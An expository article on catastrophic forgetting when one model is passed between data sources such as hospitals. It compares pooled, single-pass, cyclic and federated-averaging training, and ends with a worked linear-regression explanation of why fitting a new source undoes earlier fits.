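# Catastrophic forgetting when a model is handed from one data source to the next

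## Training one model on data that stays in separate places

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's large loss of performance on earlier data when it is trained further on different data. Researchers have known about it since the late 1980s. It has become a practical problem for organisations that want to train a single model on all of their data but cannot share the data with each other. They can send the model around instead, but if each organisation trains it in turn, the result usually favours the data that came last. A *source* is any place that holds training data which stays there, such as a hospital, a drug company or a data centre.

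### What a gradient contains

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. A *loss* function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on some set of examples, so a lower loss is better. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and then does it again, many thousands of times:

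$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

$w$ stands for all the weights, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. An *epoch* is one pass through a whole data set.

Suppose four hospitals, A to D, have equally many patients each. Their joint loss is the average of their four separate losses, and its gradient is the average of their four gradients. Hospital B can compute only its own gradient, $\nabla L_B$, which is averaged over B's patients and includes none of A's. A short step against this gradient will lower the loss at B, but it may raise or lower the loss at A, and B cannot tell which from its own computation. If all the data were in one place, each small batch would mix examples from the four hospitals, and A's examples would soon correct a step that raised A's loss. Any method that leaves the data in separate places needs a substitute for this mixing.

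### Why the data stay put

*Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks* (Chang, Balachandar and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons why hospitals may not pool their data. High-resolution images take up a lot of storage and are cumbersome to move. Law or ethics often forbids sharing them. Patient data are also valuable, so an institution might prefer to keep them.

The legal reason for keeping data separate has since become stronger. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025), in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the US health privacy law HIPAA as rules that make studies across several centres harder. The EU's regulation on a European Health Data Space will allow a limited form of pooling. From 26 March 2029, public access bodies will let approved users work on health records from many holders,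 but only inside a secure processing environment from which users may download only non-personal data.

Data outside medicine is also often kept in separate places, but for different reasons. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) lists scientific data sets that are proprietary, export-controlled or classified. In one project it describes, three US nuclear security laboratories (Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos) train language models on proprietary data held at all three sites, and share only model weights. Malpetti and colleagues mention a consortium of ten pharmaceutical companies that built drug-discovery models this way. For language models in general, the survey *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) gives privacy, bandwidth and storage costs as the reasons many owners cannot or will not centralise their data.

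Two of the original arguments for moving the model instead of the data are weaker now. Chang and colleagues wrote that a model needs far less storage than the patient data, which was true of their image classifiers. A language model with 70 billion weights takes about 130 GB per copy, according to Kotevska and colleagues, and copies of that size strained the shared machines that had to combine them. Chang and colleagues also wrote that the model contains no individually identifiable patient information, but deep networks can memorise training examples. Malpetti and colleagues describe leaks through both the updates that sites exchange and the finished weights, though they argue that many published attacks assume unrealistic access. Keeping data in place reduces exposure but does not remove it, so it matters who gets to see which version of the model.

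### Four arrangements

Chang and colleagues simulated four hospitals, each with 1,500 patients and one retinal photograph per patient, to train a model to tell healthy eyes from those with diabetic disease. Every arrangement uses the same four hospitals.

In *pooled training*, the hospitals send copies of their photographs once to a central site, which shuffles the data from all 6,000 patients together and trains a single model. The hospitals see nothing until the model is finished. Researchers compare the other schemes with pooled training, even where it would be illegal.

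In a *single-pass hand-off*, hospital A trains the model until its validation loss, the loss on patients held out of training, stops improving. A then sends the weights to B, which trains the model the same way on its own patients and sends the new weights to C. C does the same and sends its weights to D, which trains last. Each hospital trains once, and the weights are transferred three times. The weights B receives were trained only on A's patients, so any patient information they leak is about A's patients. Only D has the finished model until it sends copies to the others.

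In a *cyclic hand-off*, the model follows the same route but spends less time at each hospital. Each hospital trains it for a fixed number of epochs before passing it on, and D returns it to A to start again. Chang and colleagues tried from twenty epochs per visit down to one. A *round* is one visit to every participating source, so with four hospitals it takes four transfers. Each hospital always receives the model its predecessor has just trained. Souza, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center distributed learning approach for Parkinson's disease classification*, drew a new random order for every cycle in some of their runs, and call the scheme the *traveling model*. In practice, a server often relays the weights from one site to the next, as in NVIDIA's *Hello Cyclic Weight Transfer*, a tutorial for the company's federated training software in which each site trains for one epoch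 per visit.

*Federated averaging* trains the hospitals' copies of the model in parallel instead of passing one model from hospital to hospital. In each round, a server sends the same weights to all four hospitals, each hospital trains its copy for an agreed number of *local steps* (weight updates on its own data), and the server averages the returned copies into one model for the next round. A round takes eight transfers, four out and four back, compared with four in a cyclic round. *A comparative study of federated learning methods for COVID-19 detection* (Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen, 2024) reports about the same ratio in a simulation, with 6.9 GB of traffic for fifteen rounds of averaging and 3.4 GB for fifteen cyclic rounds. Unlike in cyclic training, a hospital sees its own copy and the averages but never a neighbour's copy. The server sees all four copies unless the hospitals encrypt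 their updates so that it can read only the sum.

In the sequential schemes, the other three hospitals can do nothing useful for the model while B trains. Li and Lyu (2024), in *Sharp Bounds for Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, use this difference to distinguish sequential from parallel training. In sequential training, a participant starts its local updates only after receiving the weights from the previous one, while in parallel training all participants work independently.

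Researchers use the term "federated learning" inconsistently. Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Federated learning in medicine*, reserve it for the parallel scheme and contrast it with schemes that hand the model from one site to the next. Li and Lyu, like Darzi and colleagues, count the sequential schemes as federated learning too. A finding that "federated learning" does better or worse than another method therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition applies.

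| Arrangement | Chang and colleagues | Sheller and colleagues | Darzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | centrally hosted data | collaborative data sharing | centralized data sharing |
| Single-pass hand-off | single weight transfer | institutional incremental learning | single weight transfer |
| Cyclic hand-off | cyclical weight transfer | cyclic institutional incremental learning | cyclic weight transfer |
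| Federated averaging | not included | federated learning | federated averaging |

### When the sources differ

Chang and colleagues simulated four hospitals by random sampling, with healthy and diseased eyes in equal proportion at each, so each hospital's data is a small but representative sample of the whole. This is the easy case, because gradients computed at different hospitals tend to point in roughly the same direction.

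Data from real sources are usually *heterogeneous*, or "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that their distribution differs from source to source. Sheller and colleagues name differences in the populations that hospitals serve and in their instruments as causes. These differences can be large. The data set of Souza and colleagues holds 1,817 brain scans from 83 centres on 23 types of scanner, and several centres had fewer than five scans to train on. The 42 centres of one contributing study supplied only healthy participants, and the six centres of another supplied only patients with Parkinson's disease. A model that trained for long at one of those six could learn never to answer "healthy", because it would get no healthy examples there.

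Experimenters who want to control the amount of heterogeneity usually manufacture it. They take one ordinary data set with labelled classes and deal it out to imaginary sources in unequal mixtures, which they draw from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution whose every draw is a set of proportions adding up to one. For source $i$ and $K$ classes they draw

$$p_i \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$$

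where $\mathbf{1}_K$ is a list of $K$ ones, and then give source $i$ examples of each class in the proportions $p_i$. The number $\alpha$ controls the skew, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the sources more lopsided. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, took the idea from earlier work by Yurochkin and colleagues and spread it over a continuous range. They dealt 50,000 small images in ten classes to 100 sources of 500 images each, at eight values of $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, all sources have the same mixture. As it approaches zero, each source holds a single class.

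The method is still common. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses it with $\alpha = 0.5$, which the paper treats as severe heterogeneity, and extends it to a collection of mathematics questions by using question type as the class.

Two experiments that both report $\alpha = 0.5$ may have quite different amounts of skew. The formula above multiplies $\alpha$ by a list of ones, while Hsu and colleagues multiply it by a list of class shares that add up to one. With ten equally common classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, a class's share at a source has a mean of 10% in both versions, but its standard deviation is about 12 percentage points with the formula above and about 24 with theirs.

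The Dirichlet split varies only the mixture of labels. The simulated sources all draw their images from the same cameras and the same population, so a method that works at small $\alpha$ has not been tested on a change of scanner. Souza and colleagues add that in the usual simulations most of the artificial centres hold plenty of data, unlike many small clinics.

### Forgetting, and how to measure it

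Researchers knew that a network could forget one mixture of data when trained on another before any of these schemes existed. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the addition facts that involve one (such as 2 + 1), and then the facts that involve two. After a single round of practice on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones correctly. In a companion experiment with two lists of word pairs, the network learned both lists when it studied them together, but lost the first when it studied them in sequence. Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in 1990 for networks of several sizes and types. French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) notes that these two papers are generally credited with bringing the problem to researchers' attention. The problem reflects the *stability–plasticity* trade-off, in which a learner has to change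 to take in something new, but the changes can damage what it already holds. A lookup table is stable because a new entry disturbs no old one, but it cannot generalise to inputs it has never seen. Neural networks generalise because many examples share the same weights, but this sharing also means that learning new examples can damage what they learned from old ones. Larger and deeper networks still have this problem, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes modern deep networks as almost completely lacking the ability to learn continually.

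When a model is handed from one hospital to the next, someone has to choose how many local gradient steps to take at each one. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure for linear models, with tasks in place of hospitals. Training on task $t$ starts from the weights left by task $t-1$ and takes $N_t$ gradient steps on the loss of task $t$ alone. A larger $N_t$ fits the current task more closely but moves the weights further from where they started.

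Researchers usually define forgetting as the rise in loss on an earlier source after later training. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, give the average over all earlier sources as

$$F_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\big(L_i(w_t) - L_i(w_i)\big)$$

where $w_i$ are the weights just after training at source $i$, $w_t$ are the weights now, and $L_i$ is the loss on test data from source $i$. Suppose hospital A's loss was 0.30 when A finished training and is 0.60 after D has finished. Suppose B's went from 0.28 to 0.40 and C's from 0.25 to 0.22. The changes are 0.30, 0.12 and −0.03, so $F_4$ is 0.13. The negative term means that D's patients helped the model with C's. *Backward transfer* is the usual name for that, and *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) treats it as the counterpart of forgetting.

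Theoretical work often uses another measure. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) defines forgetting as the average training loss on all the tasks seen so far. If the model fits each task perfectly when first trained on it, the loss starts from zero and the two definitions nearly coincide. But the second can never be negative, so, as Lin and colleagues object, it cannot show backward transfer. The 2022 paper calls forgetting "catastrophic" only if, for some order of tasks, the worst-case forgetting does not shrink to zero however long training continues, whereas most experimenters use the word to mean a large drop.

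A low $F_t$ can also mislead. If the model trains for only a few steps at hospital A, it learns little there and has little to forget, so $F_t$ may be near zero even for a model that performs poorly at every hospital. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the final model's average error over all tasks. The hospital studies mostly measure final performance too, by comparing the final model's accuracy with that of a model trained on pooled data. The gap between the two includes forgetting and any other loss of accuracy caused by the hand-off.

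## What happened when hospitals passed a model along

Chang and colleagues knew of no earlier work on the best way to send a deep network from one institution to the next when they set up their four simulated hospitals. They used a public collection of 35,126 retinal photographs of 17,563 patients. They kept only left eyes, because a patient's two eyes tend to be healthy or diseased together, and dropped the mild cases, which fall between healthy and diseased. A model that guessed would be right half the time. They gave each hospital 1,500 patients and set aside 3,000 more for validation and 3,000 for the final test. They capped the hospitals at 1,500 because accuracy levels off as training data grow, and a hospital with more patients might have come near that limit on its own.

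They trained a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image classifier, under each scheme. They also tried an *ensemble*, in which each hospital trains its own model from scratch and the prediction for a new patient is the average of the four models' outputs. The ensemble is a useful control because it combines what the models learned from all four hospitals' data, without training at one hospital overwriting what a model learned at another.

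Chang and colleagues then repeated everything on two other collections. One held 1,508 X-ray images of breast masses, benign or malignant, with about 260 training images at each hospital. The other held ordinary photographs in 20 classes, sampled from the large public collection ImageNet, with 75 images of each class at each hospital. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly.

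| Training scheme | Retinas | Breast masses | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital alone (average of four) | 56.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 |
| Ensemble of the four | 60.0 | 61.1 | 38.6 |
| Single-pass hand-off | 68.1 | 61.1 | 37.9 |
| Cyclic hand-off, by length of visit | 75.9–77.8 | 65.4–69.9 | 46.6–49.3 |
| Pooled training | 78.7 | 70.7 | 48.9 |

A retinal model trained only on the last hospital's data had 58.2% accuracy. Passing the model through the other three hospitals first, once each, raised that to 68.1%, still more than ten points below a model trained on pooled data. Measured against the average single-hospital model, the single pass achieved about half of the gain from pooling on the retinal images and little more than a third on the other two collections. On the ImageNet photographs, it did slightly worse than an ensemble of four models, each trained at only one hospital.

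Some of these differences could be due to chance. The breast test set had only 229 images, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about three points. The order of the schemes on that set is therefore uncertain, except for the gap between pooling and the single pass. The retinal test set had 3,000 images, which reduces the standard error to below one point.

### A loss between identical hospitals

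Chang and colleagues assigned patients to hospitals at random, so differing populations cannot explain the drop in performance on retinal images. But chance differences between samples still matter when a hospital has only 1,500 images and trains on them repeatedly. The gradient at each hospital reflects both what is true of retinas in general and what happens to be true of its own sample. If most of its diseased eyes come from darker photographs, learning to associate darkness with disease will lower the loss there, just as learning to recognise haemorrhages does. One step in that direction does little harm, but training until the validation loss stops improving takes many steps, and the chance patterns push the model the same way each time. The models trained at single hospitals show this *overfitting*, as on average they classified 67% of their own training patients correctly but only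 56% of new ones.

Overfitting is not the whole explanation, though. The pooled model was by far the best, even though it did about eleven points better on its training patients (89.4%) than on new ones. The single-pass model had almost no gap, with 70.4% accuracy on all 6,000 training patients and 68.1% on the test patients, so it ended up fitting the hospitals' joint data poorly. Each hospital may have undone part of what the model learned at the previous ones, or training at each may have stopped early because the validation loss levelled off once the model had learned what it could from 1,500 images. Choosing between these explanations would require the final model's accuracy on hospital A's training patients and on hospital D's separately, but Chang and colleagues give a single figure for all four hospitals. Their retinal experiment therefore shows that a single pass loses accuracy,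 but not how much of the loss is due to forgetting.

In the cyclic runs by Chang and colleagues, returning to each hospital helped more than shortening the visits. Even with visits of 20 epochs, long enough for plenty of local overfitting, the model reached 76.1%, about eight points higher than with a single pass. The average was 76.1% for visits of 20, 10 or 5 epochs and 77.5% for visits of 4, 2 or 1, a statistically significant difference. Short visits help because no hospital trains the model long enough to pull the weights far toward its own sample. Later schemes adopted them; *HarmonyTM*, for example, describes a model that makes thirty passes through 83 centres, training for one epoch at each.

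The most striking run split the 6,000 retinal patients among 20 hospitals of 300. A model trained at one of these hospitals alone had an accuracy of 49.8%, about the same as a coin toss. When all 20 passed the model around, training it for one epoch per visit, it reached 78.7%, the same as a model trained on the pooled data. Evidently, 300 patients per hospital is enough if the model keeps moving between hospitals.

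Chang and colleagues acknowledged that the similarity of their hospitals was a limitation. Their 2018 journal version included a case in which one hospital had low-resolution images, or fewer images with unbalanced classes, but the other hospitals' data were still random samples. Nobody yet knew what would happen at hospitals that really differed.

### Brain tumours at ten real hospitals

Sheller, Reina and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Institutional Deep Learning Modeling Without Sharing Patient Data*, studied that question using brain scans from BraTS, a public competition whose organisers had collected scans from many hospitals. The organisers had recorded which hospital each patient came from, so the researchers could split the scans by hospital. The task was *segmentation*, in which the model marks every pixel that belongs to the tumour. They used only one type of MRI image, from patients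 with high-grade glioma, an aggressive brain tumour.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because most of a brain scan is not tumour and a model that marks nothing would get most pixels right. Researchers use the *Dice score* instead:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}$$

$P$ is the set of pixels that the model marked as tumour, $T$ is the set that the experts marked, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a set. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. For example, if a tumour covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80, of which 72 lie inside the tumour, the score is 2 × 72 / (80 + 100), or 0.80. Expert neuroradiologists' markings of whole brain tumours score about 0.85 against one another, so a model that scores 0.86 has little room left to improve.

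*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* shows that the Dice score depends heavily on the size of the structure. A model that misses one pixel of a four-pixel structure scores 0.86, while one that misses a single pixel out of 400 scores 0.999. *Inter-observer variability in breast segmentation* rejects plain Dice for breast tissue partly for this reason. Size matters less for whole tumours, which are fairly large. An average score can also hide how errors are spread across patients, since a fall from 0.86 to 0.80 may mean slightly rougher outlines for everybody or a complete miss in a few patients.

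After the researchers held out 45 patients, the largest of the ten hospitals had 70 patients to train on and the others had 27, 17, 12, 11, 9, 6, 6, 4 and 3. Pooled training scored 0.862 on the held-out scans. Federated averaging scored 0.852, with a standard deviation of 0.002 between runs. The cyclic hand-off scored 0.82 and the single pass 0.803, and both varied about twenty times as much.

The comparison favors the pooled model in two ways. Its score is the best of several runs from different starting weights, while the others are averages over runs, and it was trained on 178 patients rather than 165. The cyclic score is an average over every cycle of every run, including bad cycles that could sensibly be discarded. The best cyclic models scored as well as averaging did, so with real hospitals the cyclic scheme could produce a good model, but it did not do so reliably.

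Sheller and colleagues also dealt the patients out at random to between 4 and 32 simulated hospitals. Pooled training again scored 0.862.

| Hospitals | Average training patients at each | Federated averaging | Cyclic hand-off | Single-pass hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.5 | 0.862 | 0.843 | 0.841 |
| 8 | 22.2 | 0.865 | 0.839 | 0.823 |
| 16 | 11.1 | 0.863 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| 32 | 5.6 | 0.857 | 0.809 | 0.701 |

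With 32 hospitals, averaging reached 99.3% of the pooled score and the single pass reached 81.2%. The researchers point out that randomly splitting patients into groups of five or six does not produce similar groups, so these hospitals differed by chance. The stopping rule probably lowered the single-pass score further. In the single-pass runs, each hospital trained until the score on its own validation patients had not improved for eight epochs, then passed on its best version. A very small hospital has hardly any patients to validate on. In the real split, the hospitals with four or five patients could set aside only one each for validation.

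The cyclic results seem to contradict those of Chang and colleagues, who found that cycling a model through 20 hospitals matched training on pooled data. But their hospitals had 300 patients each, compared with about eleven in the 16-hospital run here. The two studies also used different tasks, networks and optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), so patient numbers are the most obvious explanation but may not be the only one.

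### The first hospital's score

Sheller and colleagues also looked for forgetting directly, which Chang and colleagues had not done. During cyclic training on the real split, they tracked the model's Dice score on the training scans of the first hospital in the sequence. The score peaked immediately after each visit to that hospital and fell while the model trained at the other nine, so on each return the model had to relearn part of what it had learned there. During federated averaging, the score on the same scans stayed high throughout.

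This is better evidence of forgetting than a low final score, because it links each drop in score to training at another hospital. However, the model was tested on scans it had trained on, so part of each peak may be memorised detail about particular patients, and losing that does no harm to new patients. Sheller and colleagues suspected that forgetting caused the large swings in the cyclic results, but left the question for later work.

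### The 2020 repeat

Sheller and colleagues ran a fuller version in 2020, with 210 training patients from the ten hospitals, 88 of them at hospital 1. They ran every scheme many times with different starting weights and validation patients. The larger change was that they also tested the models on 55 further scans from the BraTS competition and on patients from two places that had contributed no training data, 18 from Washington University in St. Louis and 29 from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. In separate runs, they trained on nine hospitals and tested on all the patients of the tenth, leaving out each hospital in turn. All the figures are average Dice scores.

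| Training scheme | Validation patients of the ten hospitals | Further BraTS scans | Washington University | MD Anderson | Left-out hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.862 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.828 | 0.840 |
| Federated averaging | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.771 | 0.820 | 0.835 |
| Cyclic, "best local" version | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.775 | 0.820 | 0.831 |
| Cyclic, "random local" version | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.758 | 0.808 | 0.804 |
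| Single pass, smallest hospital first | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.781 | 0.785 |
| Hospital 1 alone | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.731 | 0.773 | – |
| One hospital alone (average of ten) | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.666 | 0.705 | – |

At Washington University, which was not one of the ten training hospitals, even the pooled model scored 0.08 lower than on those hospitals' own validation patients. The choice of hand-off scheme matters, but this drop is larger than the gap between pooled training and any of the schemes.

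The single pass visited the hospitals from smallest to largest, so hospital 1, with 88 of the 210 patients, trained last. The resulting model scored 0.825 on the ten hospitals' validation patients, while a model trained only on hospital 1's data scored 0.824. By that measure the other nine hospitals had contributed almost nothing, though they did add 0.02 at Washington University and 0.008 at MD Anderson. Sheller and colleagues chose this order because it did better than the reverse in early trials. The order also favoured the single pass, because hospital 1's data produced by far the best single-hospital model. A pass that ended at a hospital with four patients would presumably have produced a much weaker model.

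The researchers conclude that passing the model through the hospitals once heavily biases it toward whichever hospital trains last. Earlier hospitals can only influence the starting point of later ones, and no hospital trains after the last one to correct its bias. The problem would exist even if the model forgot little at each step.

The learning curves show the same forgetting. Sheller and colleagues plotted the score on all ten hospitals' validation patients after each epoch. With pooled training and averaging, the score rises and levels off. In the single pass, it drops abruptly at some points because a hospital that takes over the model can undo earlier progress. In the cyclic scheme, the score falls and recovers in a pattern that repeats with every tour of the hospitals, but each tour ends somewhat higher than the last, so the forgetting is only partial. The plot exaggerates how slowly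 the hand-off schemes learn, because in an epoch of averaging all ten hospitals go through their data in parallel, whereas in an epoch of the sequential schemes only one does.

Better starting weights have not eliminated the single-pass loss. *Data Efficiency and Transfer Robustness in Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2025) took Cellpose, a widely used model that outlines cells in microscope images, and trained it further on images from a narrower domain. Its Dice score on the original images fell from 0.855 to 0.080. Training on both sets together avoided the collapse, and training in the opposite order did less damage. *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning* followed one model through a sequence of blood-cell data sets and found a large loss on the first. The experiments included versions built on *foundation models*, large networks already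 trained on many pathology images. Both results are much closer to a change of hospital than McCloskey and Cohen's addition facts were. The Cellpose loss is far larger than any in the tumour studies, where every hospital had the same kind of scan and the same thing to find.

### Which version to keep

Training produces a long series of versions of the model, and the last one is seldom the best. With pooled data, the researcher can easily choose the best version by scoring each one on validation patients from all the hospitals.

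Federated averaging allows almost the same thing without extra model transfers. Before training, each hospital scores the round's shared model on its own validation patients, then sends the score back with its update. The server combines the ten scores to measure how well that version works across all the hospitals.

In a hand-off, the hospitals never all hold the same version of the model. Suppose the model has just finished its twelfth visit to hospital C, and C sends it to D. C can test that version on its own patients, and D can test it on arrival, before training changes it. The other eight hospitals never receive it, and C's result is likely to be too favorable because C has just trained the model, so nobody can tell whether that version works well for all ten.

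Chang and colleagues fixed the number of cycles and kept the last model. They could do so because they had a shared validation set of 3,000 patients, on which accuracy did not fall as the cycles went on. Sheller and colleagues object that real hospitals have no shared validation set unless they share patients, which is what they were trying to avoid. The set in Chang's retinal study was twice as large as any hospital's training set. They also point out that accuracy on the tumour scans fell repeatedly, so training could stop at one of the low points if the number of cycles were fixed.

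They therefore tried two ways of choosing a model. Under both, each hospital stores the version that scored best on its own validation patients at any time during training, which leaves ten candidates. In the *random local* method, the collaboration picks one of the ten at random. In the *best local* method, every candidate goes to every hospital, and the collaboration picks the one with the best score across all the validation patients.

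The gap between best local and random local was larger than the gap between averaging and pooling. On the ten hospitals' validation patients, best local scored 0.853 and random local 0.824. Random local also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.035 against 0.006. In the left-out tests, best local scored 0.831 and random local 0.804. With a random choice, the cyclic scheme did no better on the ten hospitals' validation patients than hospital 1 did by itself, even though one of the ten candidates was usually nearly as good as the averaged model. The cyclic scheme's lower performance in this study came largely from not knowing which model to pick.

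Choosing the version that does best on one hospital's patients is risky. The best version for hospital 6 has probably just been trained there, so it is likely to be the one most biased toward that hospital. Hospital 6 had four patients in all, so it chose its candidate based on a single scan.

Best local avoids most of that risk but requires more communication. Sending each of ten candidates to nine other hospitals takes 90 transfers, as much traffic as nine extra tours of the model. It also shows every hospital nine models trained most recently on the others' data, which gives up the privacy advantage of a chain in which each hospital receives only its predecessor's model. And it can only choose among the ten candidates. A version that was second best at every hospital, and perhaps the best overall, has already been discarded. The researchers had worked out in 2018 that a full check after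 every cycle would mean sending the model to each hospital one extra time per cycle and having someone combine the scores. That would arguably make the scheme more complicated than averaging, and it would need more communication.

On this evidence, the researchers preferred averaging, which is steadier because the server combines the updates from all ten hospitals before any one hospital can dominate. *OpenFL* describes a later parallel training project on brain tumours with 71 clinical sites, led by the University of Pennsylvania, where several of the researchers worked.

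The preference does not hold everywhere. Yamada, Hanaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of distributed learning for automated lesion detection in head MR images*, trained one model to find aneurysms and another to find brain metastases. Each task had three data sources, divided by scanner manufacturer. They tested both averaging and the cyclic hand-off. Which method did better depended on the task, but the better one matched or beat pooled training. With only three sources, the model soon returns to each one, and for the aneurysms all three had the same number of training cases. These conditions are closer to those of the retinal study than to those of the ten hospitals with between 4 and 88 patients.

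Averaging also leaves open the question of which version of the model to keep. In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, three real sites trained in parallel with software that kept only the weights from the final round. Extra rounds improved the model at some sites and made it worse at others. The researchers chose 50 rounds as a compromise between the sites and acknowledged that this might not be the best number.

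## Why fitting the next source undoes the last one

In Chang's and Sheller's experiments, forgetting is hard to separate from the effects of overfitting, stopping rules and tiny validation sets. A linear model with two weights has none of these complications and still forgets. Most of the argument below follows *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, which analyses models of this kind.

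A linear model multiplies each number in the input $x$ by a weight and adds up the results, so its answer is $w \cdot x$. Write the inputs held by source $m$ as the rows of a matrix $X_m$, and the right answers as a list $y_m$. The source's loss is the sum of the squared errors:

$$L_m(w) = \lVert X_m w - y_m \rVert^2$$

The model is *overparameterised*, meaning here that it has more weights than any source has independent inputs, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit any one source perfectly. We also assume that at least one setting, $w^*$, fits every source perfectly. This assumption is generous because it means that no later source contradicts an earlier one.

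### Training moves to the nearest fit

The gradient of this loss, $2X_m^\top(X_m w - y_m)$, is a sum of source $m$'s inputs, each scaled by twice the model's current error on it. Gradient descent at source $m$ can therefore move the weights only in directions spanned by those inputs.

Suppose the model arrives with weights $w_{t-1}$ and trains until the loss is zero, at $w_t$. Let $w'$ be any other weights that fit this source. Since $w'$ and $w_t$ give the same answer on every input there, the difference between them is perpendicular to all those inputs, and so to the whole move from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

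$$\lVert w' - w_{t-1} \rVert^2 = \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert^2 + \lVert w' - w_t \rVert^2$$

so $w'$ is farther from the starting point than $w_t$ is. Of all the weights that fit the current source, gradient descent ends at the nearest:

$$w_t = \arg\min_w \lVert w - w_{t-1} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_t w = y_t$$

Geometers call this move a *projection*. It is like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line. For a source with a single input $x$ of length 1, the whole of training comes down to one line of arithmetic:

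$$w_t = w_{t-1} + (y - w_{t-1} \cdot x)\, x$$

Stefan Kaczmarz published this rule in 1937 as a way of solving a system of linear equations one equation at a time.

The projection depends on the earlier sources only through its starting point $w_{t-1}$. Choosing the nearest fit limits how far the weights move, but it treats movement in every direction equally, including directions that an earlier fit depends on. No term in the formula keeps $X_{t-1} w = y_{t-1}$ true.

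### Two sources by hand

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1). Source 1 has one example, with input (1, 0) and answer 1. Source 2 also has one example, with input $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and answer $\sqrt{2}$. The true weights give both answers exactly.

The weights start at (0, 0). At source 1 the model outputs 0, which is 1 too low, so training adds 1 × (1, 0). The weights become (1, 0), and the error at source 1 falls to zero. At source 2 the model outputs $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. The correct output is about 1.41, so the model is 0.71 too low, and training adds 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (0.5, 0.5). The weights become (1.5, 0.5), and the output at source 2 is now correct. But the model now outputs 1.5 at source 1 instead of 1, so its error there has risen from 0 to 0.5.

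Source 2's example is fit by any two weights that add up to 2. The weights start at (1, 0), and training on source 1 has already set the first one correctly, so only the second should rise, by 1. But nothing in source 2's data indicates which weight is wrong. Its input involves both equally, so gradient descent raises each by 0.5. This is the shortest move that fits the example, with a length of 0.71, whereas the correct move to (1, 1) has a length of 1.

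The second hand-off still brought the weights closer to the true weights, $w^* = (1, 1)$. The squared distance from $w^*$ was 2 at the start, 1 after source 1 and 0.5 after source 2. In general, a hand-off never moves the weights farther from $w^*$, because $w^*$ is among the fits for every source and projecting onto a set that contains $w^*$ never increases the distance to it. The total squared error on the two sources fell from 0.5 to 0.25 during the second hand-off. The model forgot part of source 1 but improved overall, which is also why cycling through the two sources repeatedly eventually works.

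If the model trained at source 2 first, it would forget nothing. Training there would move the weights straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which also fits source 1. This is a coincidence of the example, because the line from the starting point to the true weights is parallel to source 2's input.

### The angle between the sources

Now turn source 2's input to an arbitrary angle $\theta$ from source 1's, so that it is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and keep the true weights at (1, 1). After source 1 the weights are (1, 0) as before. At source 2 the model's answer falls short by $\sin\theta$, and training adds that shortfall times the input:

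$$w_2 = (1,0) + \sin\theta\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta) = (1 + \sin\theta\cos\theta,\ \sin^2\theta)$$

Source 1's answer is simply the first weight, so the error there is now $\sin\theta\cos\theta$.

| Angle between the inputs | Correction needed at source 2 ($\sin\theta$) | Share of it that falls on source 1's input ($\cos\theta$) | Error at source 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
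| 10° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 80° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the two inputs are identical, the model already answers source 2 correctly, so its weights don't change. If they are at right angles, source 2 needs a large correction, but all of it goes into the second weight, which source 1 never uses. Partly overlapping sources interfere most because source 2 still needs a substantial correction, and much of it changes weights that source 1 relies on.

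*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* measures forgetting as the average error over the sources seen so far. Source 2's error is zero, so forgetting here is $\tfrac12\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta$, or 0.125 at 45 degrees. The maximum for any two sources in a single pass is also 0.125, provided that neither the true weights nor the data exceed a size of 1.

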